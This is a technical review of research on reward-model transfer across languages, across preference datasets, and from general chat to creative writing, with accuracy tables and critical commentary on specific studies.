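The Santali score of 43.8% probably doesn't show reversed transfer, because the same reward model scored 61.0% on Bai and colleagues' data in Santali. A reward model that had reliably learned the opposite preference would probably fail on both. It seems more likely that the model has learned little Santali and relies on surface features that tend to match the preferred response in one collection and the rejected response in the other.

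RELIC leaves the reward model unchanged. Before the reward model scores a response, a second model called a retriever picks good and bad examples from related languages with more data, such as Hindi and Bengali, and places them ahead of the prompt. To train the retriever, Ghosal and colleagues took responses in the target language that were already labeled "good" or "bad". For each response, they tried many pairs of one good and one bad example. The retriever learned to pick the pair that gave a good response the highest score or a bad response the lowest.

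Both parts of the method helped. A standard retriever that chose examples from the target language averaged 57.8% accuracy over the four languages. Accuracy rose to 64.1% with examples from related languages added, 64.3% with the new training method alone, and 68.1% with both.

However, the retriever receives the response before it selects the examples, so it may learn to recognize good responses and find examples that raise their scores. That would make it a second reward model trained on target-language labels. Some of the gain may come from those labels rather than from better use of the English judgments. RELIC needs only individually labelled responses, which are easier to collect than pairs, but it isn't zero-shot reuse.

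### Building preference pairs in other languages

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott used an English-trained reward model to create preference pairs in other languages. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt in each language. They scored the responses with the Skywork reward model, then used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. They then trained the language model on these pairs with DPO.

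DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so a reward model that scores all Danish text too high does no harm if both responses are in Danish. In the version trained on all the languages together, a pair could also mix two languages, and then such a shift can change their order. For one of the two models, average scores differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, compared with a spread of about 6 points within each language. This is a much smaller problem than Zhou and colleagues found across 23 languages.

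The researchers tested the method on EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B. On a set of reading, knowledge and language tests, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, each with single-language and joint training). The paper's text reports 11 improvements for aya-3B, but its table shows only seven, all smaller than one point. Neither model's score fell by more than 1.3 points. Fine-tuning on translated example answers lowered aya-3B's score in every setting, by as much as 11.3 points.

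The gains were clearer on open-ended requests. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the trained EuroLLM-9B beat its starting version in 54% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the language, and aya-3B did so in 56% to 66%. Qwen3.6 belongs to the same model family as the reward model, so the two may share some preferences. With a judge from another company, Mistral, EuroLLM-9B still won in all seven languages, but aya-3B fell slightly below 50% in Danish and English. Mistral's model is the weaker judge on M-RewardBench, scoring 78.9% against Qwen3.6's 90.8%, which could explain part of the difference.

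EuroLLM-9B also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when the researchers trained it on each language separately. These languages have far fewer speakers than French or German, but all four use the Latin alphabet, and no human speakers judged the results.

### What speakers of a language prefer

Translated benchmarks keep the English labels, so they cannot show whether people who speak different languages want different things. But Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to judge some of their translated pairs. The speakers agreed with the English labels 84% of the time in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. In most disagreements, a speaker had chosen a helpful but harmful answer to a safety question over a refusal. The researchers treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels. Agreement then rose to between 94% and 98%.

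These disagreements could reflect local views about when to refuse. They could also come from the instructions, since the speakers may have been judging helpfulness where the benchmark rewards harmlessness. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give English speakers the same pairs and instructions.

The data that Wu and colleagues used is better suited to this question because people rated responses in each language directly. On summaries, reward models trained in a different language were only 3.5 points less accurate than those trained in the same language, and that gap reflects both poor understanding of the language and differences in preference. For dialogue, the English reward model predicted Spanish speakers' choices slightly better than the Spanish one did (68.4% versus 67.8%). Speakers of these languages therefore seem to want much the same from a summary or a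 chat response. Wu and colleagues expect transfer to be worse where a good answer depends on local culture.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called CARB for such cases. It covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language (including idioms) across ten cultures. For each question, a reward model has to pick the one culturally appropriate response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Language models wrote the correct responses from reference material about the culture, and the wrong ones from material that didn't match the question.

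The best model, a general language model acting as a judge, scored 76.5%, and the best conventional reward model scored 73.0%. Safety questions were easy for most models, while questions about values, taken from an international opinion survey, were the hardest. When the researchers edited some of the responses, the strongest models' scores changed most if the edit altered the central cultural fact. Weaker models' scores changed more when the edit changed the wording or language, or removed the culture's name.

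General multilingual accuracy was a poor guide to this ability. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting models on questions about different cultures. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained models' performance, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. Training a 7-billion-parameter judge to write out cultural criteria before choosing raised its score from 62.6% to 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, but only from 77.1% to 80.4% on the same languages in M-RewardBench.

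A reward model may judge facts about a culture correctly without matching its speakers' preferences. For example, it might score answers about Vietnamese holidays accurately but favour phrasing that sounds foreign to Vietnamese readers. *MENLO* (2025), a project at Meta, collected 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties to measure whether responses read as if a native speaker had written them. Language models used as judges agreed with these preferences less than human annotators did. Training on the new judgments improved the models substantially, but some differences from human judgment remained.

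## Between datasets that claim to measure the same quality

Public preference collections usually carry a label such as "helpful" or "harmless". Le and colleagues tested whether collections with the same label are interchangeable, using three labelled helpful and three labelled harmless. They trained reward models on only one collection and tested them on the other two with the same label.

### Three versions of each label

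Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless are the two halves of Bai and colleagues' human judgments. For HelpSteer3, several people graded how much better one response was than the other. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback by rating responses on several qualities. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes people and an AI system jointly labelling responses, mostly to prompts that language models had written. RAIL applies several "responsible AI" criteria. *RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025) mentions a scoring tool that covers fairness, safety and privacy, but it isn't clear whether people or a model labelled the RAIL pairs.

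| Collection | Label | Who judged | Average prompt (tokens) | Average preferred response (tokens) | Preferred response is the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpful | People | 162 | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpful | People | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpful | GPT-4 | 182 | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmless | People | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | People and AI | 61 | 82 | 38% |
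| RAIL | Harmless | Unclear | 137 | 47 | 34% |

The next two tables give the pairwise accuracy, in percent, of reward models trained on each collection's original labels. The first number in each cell is for Llama-3.1-8B and the second is for Qwen3-8B.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 / 71.3 | 67.8 / 65.4 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
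| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 / 63.0 | 71.3 / 69.7 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

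On helpfulness, models always did best when trained on the same collection they were tested on. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 72.6% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful, so its lead over guessing was only about half as large. Judgments were not interchangeable even between the two collections labeled by people. Training on one and testing on the other lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points in both model families, while the pairings that involved GPT-4's labels lowered it by 2 to 10 points.

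Harmlessness transferred better than helpfulness, with an average loss of 2.0 points compared with 8.4, but PKU-SafeRLHF accounts for most of that difference. Models trained on either of the other two collections beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF on its own test pairs by 3 to 7 points, and the RAIL model did so with fewer than a third as many training pairs. Label noise is unlikely to be the reason, since a model trained on another collection matched more than 95% of the test labels. PKU-SafeRLHF was also the worst training source for both of the other collections, so models may learn something narrower from its training pairs than its test pairs require.

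None of these models showed reversed transfer. Their lowest accuracy was 58.4%, for the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's data, UltraFeedback and a Skywork collection. In most cases, the model trained on a collection did best on that collection's test pairs.

### Different criteria or different text?

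The collections differ in their prompts and responses as well as their judges, so the tables cannot show how much of the loss comes from a different criterion. Length preference alone doesn't explain the loss, because judges preferred the longer response somewhat more often in all three helpfulness collections and the shorter one somewhat more often in all three harmlessness collections. A rule based on length would therefore carry over between collections with the same label.

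*Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides more direct evidence that human judges reward different things in different collections. It measured how strongly people's choices favoured various traits in three sets of general chatbot comparisons. A positive score means that people tended to choose the response with more of the trait.

| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
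| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A reward model trained on MultiPref could learn to reward bold text and politeness, but the preference for bold text would be almost useless on PRISM, and the preference for politeness almost useless on arena votes.

The label can also be vague. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited Bai and colleagues' dataset and found that the dataset lacked a clear concept of harmlessness. Developers have still used the dataset to train more than 200 models.

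Some of the loss probably comes from gaps in the training data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections and tested them on UltraFeedback pairs that a single reward model had relabelled. Accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons covered the kinds in the test. A reward model may therefore fail because its training data lacked relevant comparisons, even if the source and target judges would have agreed.

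### Training on a weaker model's labels

Le and colleagues mainly studied a different problem, how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, in place of the human supervisor. This weak teacher learned from the original labels on half of a collection's training pairs. For each pair in the other half, it then estimated the chance that each response was the better one, and an 8-billion-parameter student learned only from those estimates.

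Most of the paper's results are the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, so a negative score means that the student did worse than its teacher, not that it did worse than guessing. For example, one Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored −2.61 on Anthropic Helpful because it was 56.8% accurate and its teacher was 59.4% accurate.

The weak labels caused only a small part of the transfer loss. With ordinary training, students trained on weak labels scored 6.4 points lower on other collections than models trained on those collections' original labels. Models trained on the source collection's original labels scored 5.2 points lower, so the weak labels account for the remaining 1.2 points.

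One result suggests that HelpSteer3's judgments partly conflict with those in Anthropic Helpful. In the SEAM method, the large pretrained model writes reasons for preferring each response, based on general principles, and the weak teacher uses those reasons to choose the label. A Qwen student trained this way on HelpSteer3 pairs scored 64.2% on HelpSteer3 and 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful. The model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels scored higher on HelpSteer3, at 79.2%, but lower on Anthropic Helpful, at 58.4%.

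### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used two sets of human judgments to study how reward models come to depend on the dataset they were trained on. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. In Community Alignment, people chose the best of four responses from one model. The researchers used its English-language part, with users from India and the United States.

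Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is how much it helps a reward model to have seen a pair in training:

$$M=\mathbb{E}\big[p\mid\text{pair in the training data}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p\mid\text{pair held out}\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice. If it gives the choice a probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.40 otherwise, $M$ is 0.55. A pair that follows a general rule might have values of 0.95 and 0.93, so seeing it in training makes almost no difference.

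Training new models with and without each of PRISM's 58,000 pairs would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers chose 25 overlapping subsets of each collection and trained one reward model on each subset. Every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from 5, which gave 20 values for the first average and 5 for the second. They kept all of a user's pairs together, so that a model trained without a pair could not learn that user's taste from the user's other pairs. They then trained a small neural network to predict memorization from traits of the users and responses, and calculated how much each trait contributed to its predictions.

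Pairs with a clear winner were among the most memorized. The more strongly users preferred one response, the more confident the reward models became after training on that pair, with little improvement on similar unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorize the difficult ones. The PRISM result partly reflects their method, because the training loss for that dataset took users' ratings into account. Community Alignment has no such ratings, so the researchers estimated the strength of preference from prompts that several people had answered.

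In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which model had written each response. The reward models never received this information, but they could infer it from the style. Their average scores ranked the 21 models much as users did (Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.85). Identifying the model helps when one model writes better answers, but it misleads when a popular model gives the worse answer. The reward models often got such pairs wrong unless they had trained on them. It also doesn't help in a dataset like Community Alignment, where every response comes from the same model.

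In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on new users who had at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in English proficiency or choice of topics. Almost all of the less educated users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, aimed at people with less education, and the researchers concluded that the models were memorizing features of that wave. But education and wave overlap too closely to separate their effects, so the models may instead have done worse because these users have different preferences.

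The reward models also applied some rules too widely. On new pairs, they favoured longer, more complex responses and responses that complied with the request. They had to memorize cases where a user preferred a short answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the most memorized pairs included some where the chosen response was a single word.

An ordinary held-out test would miss most of this, because it contains the same writers and the same waves of users as the training data. The researchers recommend holding out whole groups of users or all the responses from certain models. They did not test transfer between collections, so their findings offer a possible but unproven reason for the losses that Le and colleagues measured. Held-out accuracy was best after one pass through the data, but they trained for three, which probably increased memorization.

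### Measuring a shortcut by removing it

Another way to find a shortcut is to remove the suspicious feature and see whether the score changes. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this while training reward models on HelpSteer3. It used simple rules to strip formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the chosen response while keeping its content. If the chosen response's lead over the rejected one changed a lot or reversed, the reward model was relying on style for that pair. *DynaCF* then gave the pair less weight in the loss, down to a tenth of normal, and updated these pair weights throughout training.

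In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse answer has the more attractive style. After ordinary training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 91.3% on the easy pairs and 41.3% on the hard ones, which is reversed transfer. With the new weights, it scored 91.1% and 50.0%. The reversal disappeared, but the model still did no better than guessing on the hard pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%.

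When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's score on hard pairs fell to 38.5%. At that stage, a reward model has not yet learned its shortcuts, so the test cannot identify the pairs it will learn them from.

### Anchoring the model's representations

Le and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require identifying the shortcut. A pretrained language model already represents many things that matter for judging text, and they suspect that training on one preference dataset overwrites some of them. Their method, representation anchoring, penalizes the reward model for moving too far from its starting point.

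The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before preference training and gives both versions the same prompt and response. In the final layer, each version represents every token of the response as a list of $d$ numbers. For a response of $T$ tokens, the distance between the two versions is

$$D(x,y)=\frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t-h_t^{\text{frozen}}\big\|^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the list for token $t$. Training then minimizes

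$$L=L_{\text{preference}}+\lambda\big(D(x,y_a)+D(x,y_b)\big)$$

for each pair of responses $y_a$ and $y_b$. A large $\lambda$ keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it adapt more to the source judgments. The developer discards the frozen copy after training, so the only cost is about 14% more training time.

Anchoring reduced the students' average loss on other collections from 6.4 to 5.5 points. The loss is 5.2 points even with the original labels, so anchoring removed most of the damage from the weak labels but left that 5.2-point loss in place. All the anchored models learned from a weak teacher, so the experiments don't show whether anchoring would help a developer who has the original judgments.

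Individual results also vary widely around the averages. On Anthropic Helpful, anchoring raised the accuracy of the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as training on the original labels. For the Qwen student, it lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%. Keeping a student close to the pretrained model cannot add a criterion that the source judgments lack.

Simpler ways of limiting how much the model changed gave some of the same benefit. The table shows how many points the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 gained over their teacher.

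| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Stopping early | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalizing changes to the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchoring the representations | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

The smallest of the three tested values of $\lambda$ worked best, so an even weaker anchor might do better. Anchoring also helped the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 choose among four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. It found the best response 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without it, compared with 25% for guessing.

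### Hiding the domain from the reward model

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that needs preference pairs from the source and unlabelled prompts and responses from the target. DIAL is designed to make the reward model represent source and target text in the same way, so that what the model learns from source judgments also applies to the target.

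DIAL adds two small components to a language model. One is the usual reward head, which turns the model's representation of a response into a score. The other, called a critic, tries to tell source text from target text. Each training step has three parts:

1. The critic learns to give source text higher numbers than target text. A penalty stops its output from changing too sharply, and the difference between the two averages then estimates the Wasserstein distance, the minimum cost of rearranging one distribution into the other.
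2. The language model changes its representations to shrink that difference, while the critic stays fixed.
3. The reward head and the language model learn from the source preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

If training succeeds, the critic can no longer distinguish the domains, and the reward head still separates chosen from rejected responses in the source domain. Wu and Choudhury tested this in four settings with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The first three rows show average accuracy, and the last shows the rank correlation with human scores.

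| Setting | Source judgments only | DIAL | Target judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Clean text to noisy text | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled pairs to a full collection | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Parts of essays to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The language test used Reddit votes from three forums and machine translations of the posts. DIAL beat training on English alone in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language, and on average it matched training on target judgments. In the second test, the source was Reddit posts that a language model had rewritten in formal English, and the target was the original posts. In the third, the source was ten labelled pairs from a safety collection, and the target was 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same collection. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 97% depending on the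 ten pairs chosen.

Those three tests used the same criterion in the source and the target by design. The essay test is closer to a real change of task, because people had scored fragments such as a thesis or a rebuttal, and the reward model had to score whole student essays. DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap between training on source judgments alone and training on target judgments. A simpler method, which also trained the model to imitate the preferred source responses, had a slightly higher rank correlation than DIAL (0.562 versus 0.556) but a slightly lower linear correlation.

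DIAL can also adapt a reward model to changes in a language model's responses during RLHF. Wu and Choudhury treated the original responses as the source and the latest ones as the target, and realigned the reward model after each round of PPO. On prompts where the language model had to decide whether to comply or refuse, it improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than it did with a fixed reward model.

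### When the judgment depends on the domain

Wu and Choudhury proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, a reward model's error on the target domain is at most its error on the source domain plus a multiple of the distance between the two. But the proof assumes that both domains share one true reward function. If two groups of judges saw the same responses and always made opposite choices, the distance would be zero, and a reward model that perfectly predicted one group would always be wrong about the other.

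Matching a model's representations across two domains can fail even when the true rule is the same in both. Wu and Choudhury give the example of picking the odd one out, where the right answer is a vegetable among fruits in the source and a fruit among vegetables in the target. The model could match its representations across the domains and still learn only "not fruit", which is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. They suggest using more varied target data, so that the model has to represent what makes an item odd.

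Training against the critic can also remove information that judges care about, because a trait can both reveal the domain and lead people to prefer a response. Suppose half of the source responses are refusals but only a tenth of the target responses are. A representation that clearly marks refusals then helps the critic tell the domains apart, so training pushes the model to blur the difference between refusing and answering. The same could happen to factual accuracy if a stronger language model wrote the target responses and made fewer mistakes.

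When two datasets differ in language or spelling, most of what the critic removes is probably irrelevant to the judgment. Removing information is riskier when one dataset covers helpfulness and the other harmlessness, because hiding the domain could also hide the type of request, which Bai and colleagues' pooled reward models may have depended on.

Reward models have trouble using context. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote several prompts for the same set of candidate responses, with a different response being right for each prompt. The best of the 24 reward models they tested picked the right response only 49.3% of the time.

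## From general chat to creative writing

General preference datasets contain many pairs in which one answer is wrong, off topic or unsafe. Two competent short stories usually contain no such mistakes, so people choose between them by originality, style or emotional effect. A reward model trained on general chat may therefore have learned little that helps it choose between stories.

### Pairs without an obvious mistake

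*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses, covering fiction, poetry, scripts, advertising and other kinds of writing. Two writing instructors drafted the requests and a language model expanded them. One request was for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and now serves as a cupboard. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each request.

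An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the request. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant good enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if their scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response. They also excluded pairs with large differences in length.

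These controls did not remove every clue. The preferred English responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer (962 and 792). The rejected Chinese responses had a median score of 1, which the instructions associate with awkward wording and rigid templates. These clues should have made the benchmark easier for reward models that favour longer responses or detect clumsy writing.

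### Scores close to guessing

Ying and colleagues tested four reward models that give each response a single score and three that reason in text. The reasoning models, all from the RM-R1 series, read both responses, write an analysis and then name the better one. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Single score | 46.8 | 53.5 |
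| RM-Mistral-7B | Single score | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Single score | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The single-score models averaged 52.7%. One of them, AceMath, was built for mathematics, so its result is weak evidence about general chat data. The paper also reports identical English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma in all eight genres, probably because of a copying error. RM-Mistral's 62.6% is well above what guessing would produce on 1,200 pairs.

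The paper's abstract contrasts the 52.7% with 81.8% for reasoning models, but 81.8% is the best model's score in English. The three reasoning models averaged about 65% over both languages. Reasoning alone can't explain the best model's lead, since another reasoning model of the same size scored 25 points lower in English. Ying and colleagues also used 14 general language models as judges. These averaged 53.9%, and the ones designed to reason at length did no better than the rest.

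Twelve of the 14 judges were more accurate in English than in Chinese, but the average difference was only about 3.5 points. The single-score models were about equally weak in both languages. The requests and annotators differed between the languages, so the gap doesn't show that Chinese taste is harder to predict.

Accuracy varied widely by genre. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% (2 of 11 correct) and Skywork-Gemma scored 81.8% (9 of 11). Ying and colleagues interpret such swings as a sign that reward models rely on brittle rules for each genre. But a reward model that guessed would get at most 2 or at least 9 of the 11 right about 7% of the time, so much of the spread in genres with few examples could be chance.

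### What the drop is measured against

Ying and colleagues describe a drop of 42 points, from 95% to 52.7%. The 95% is a figure for reward models on RewardBench's objective tasks, such as spotting unsafe answers and factual errors, not the average RewardBench score of the four models they tested. RewardBench's pairs also often have one clearly bad answer, so scores would drop sharply on ordinary chat pairs too.

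A table in Li, Wang and colleagues' *EnGRICH* (2026) allows a fairer comparison, because it lists scores for the same six public reward models on several benchmarks. The models scored 73% to 79% on HelpSteer3's general chat pairs, 57% to 70% on pairs of Reddit stories, and 53% to 59% on another test of writing quality. The average drop from chat was 12 points for the stories and 19 for the writing test. Both drops are substantial, but each is less than half of 42 points.

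People may also find the writing pairs harder to judge. Ying and colleagues measured agreement while training their annotators but don't report it. The large score gaps in the final pairs don't show how hard the pairs are to judge, because the researchers selected pairs for those gaps. Some pairs will have passed because an annotator happened to be generous to one response or harsh to the other, and new annotators would agree less than the gaps suggest.

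Agreement between readers varies widely in other studies of stories. Annotators in Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues' *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) agreed with one another on 77% to 85% of story pairs. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers agreed barely more often than they would by chance, and all seven made the same choice on only three pairs. How much readers can agree probably depends on how different the two stories are. Agreement also varies by subject. When experts compared long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), their agreement beyond chance was 0.35 for the arts and 0.50 for law, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

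The best reasoning model matched WritingPreferenceBench's English labels 82% of the time, so those labels can't be mostly noise. They contain a strong pattern that the single-score models missed, although the pattern might not be taste. It could be length, for example, and Ying and colleagues don't report how often the longer response was the preferred one.

Newer judges have not solved the benchmark. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 on a sample of the benchmark's pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, and giving them written criteria made almost no difference on average.

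Some of these judges often chose by position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict in 62% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. Each such pair counts as half right, so its overall accuracy of 58% implies it was right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. But Kimi-K2.6 changed its verdict in only 11% of pairs and was right on just 57% of the others, so position bias doesn't explain all the errors.

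### Learning from votes on stories

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected preferences from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts. As in other datasets built from votes, they paired two stories only if the one with more votes had been posted later. The preferred story was longer in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories were preferred equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

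Reward models trained on these pairs reached 78%, whether they gave each story a score or picked the better story without explaining why. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. The trained models had at most 12 billion parameters, and even versions with about 1 billion did well. Selecting the pairs carefully mattered more than having many of them. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without the rule about posting times did not exceed about 65%.

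Fein and colleagues then tested whether these preferences carry over to new AI-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained reward model ranked them. Crowd workers compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories and chose the top-ranked one 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. Claude's choices on these pairs were no better than chance.

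The reward model therefore transferred, but weakly. The best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart, yet people still disagreed with the ranking about 40% of the time. The stories may have been too similar for people to agree on which was better. Crowd workers may also have different tastes than Reddit voters, who reward twists and jokes. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

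### Training reward models for storytelling

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked reward models to pick the preferred story out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Four language models voted on the labels and people checked the results. When the models disagreed, people chose the labels themselves. Existing single-score reward models scored between 15% and 50%. The scores below 25% show reversed transfer, meaning that the preferences those models had already learned made them less likely to pick the right story. The best general judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%.

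Training Qwen3-8B on about 100,000 story pairs raised its accuracy from 53.5% to 75.0%. Some pairs matched a human-written story with a version that an AI system had deliberately made worse, for example by changing the ending. Existing models did much worse when the preferred story was by a person and the others were by AI systems. That bias matters because people often prefer human-written stories. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), annotators found the human-written narrative more creative in 88 of 100 pairs.

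However, training on stories doesn't always help. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained to choose between continuations of a story, using judgments from screenwriters and labels on which several language models agreed. On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, single-score models with 7 to 32 billion parameters matched the screenwriters' choices only 51.8% to 54.1% of the time. Models that reasoned before choosing matched 64.5% to 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

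In LitBench, by contrast, reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. The training method may explain the difference. Fein and colleagues taught their model to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, while Li and colleagues followed imitation with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared both methods on Reddit stories. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.7% when it imitated a larger model's reasoning, but reached 83.2% with reinforcement learning. The labels in that test came from another model, which was trained on the votes and matched held-out votes 79% of the time.

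### Accurate judges that train worse writers

Raychev and colleagues also used their reward models to train language models to write stories. The language model wrote two stories per prompt, the reward model chose one, and the researchers ran DPO on the new pairs. They rated the results with the larger model that had supplied the labels.

At every size tested, reward models that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs than those that only gave an answer, but they produced worse writing models in seven of eight settings. With each writing model at its best point, the average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the higher-rated model wins about 67% of comparisons. One reasoning reward model even produced a better writing model when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

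The larger model, rather than people, judged these stories. Like the reward models that did best, it answers without reasoning, so it may share their preferences. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only side in 42, too close to half to confirm the result. The high ratings also did not reflect how repetitive the stories were. In one setting, 94% of the stories from an answer-only writer began with the same line.

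### Error detection or taste?

Ying and colleagues argue that current preference training mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors. If so, general judgments would transfer well to tasks where people choose between responses based on mistakes, but poorly to tasks where they choose based on taste. The WorldPM results also fit this explanation, since training on more forum votes kept improving the detection of flawed answers but not the prediction of subjective preferences.

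Among the six public reward models in *EnGRICH*, success at spotting errors on RM-Bench did not predict success on stories. UltraRM-13B was the worst of the six on RM-Bench (57.2%) and the best on Reddit stories (69.8%), while CE-RM-4B scored 79.5% on RM-Bench and was the worst on stories (57.4%). In *StoryAlign*, every existing model that scored above 30% overall did better on pairs decided by fluency than on those decided by creativity. After story training, Qwen3-8B did better on the creativity pairs. A preference for error-free prose could also explain why reward models favour AI-written stories.

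Other results don't fit as well. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the losing stories generally weren't marked by errors or incoherence. Yet Claude picked the preferred story 73% of the time without training on story votes. Motwani and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model compare its own stories on one criterion at a time, adding criteria as training went on. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, so even a small general model can recognize some qualities of good writing when told what to look for. The single-score models in *Rewarding Creativity* did little better than guessing even after training on story preferences, so accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that a model was trained on the wrong preferences.

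The most plausible reading is that reward models learn some taste from general preference data but give it too little weight. Planting errors in stories would test this. If general reward models also missed planted contradictions and broken sentences, their problem would be unfamiliarity with stories rather than a lack of taste. Ying and colleagues could run a version of this test with the responses their filter removed.

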